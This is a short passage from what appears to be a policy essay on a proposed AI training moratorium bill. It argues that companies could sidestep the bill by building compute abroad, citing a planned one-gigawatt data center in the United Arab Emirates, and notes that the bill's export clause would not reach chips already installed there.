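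Companies could also build abroad. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it was building a one-gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates. One gigawatt can power about 700,000 H100s, seven times as many as are needed to complete a training run of 10^27 operations in ten months. The moratorium bill's export clause could keep more American chips out of such sites if the host country had no comparable laws, but it would not stop companies from using chips already there.
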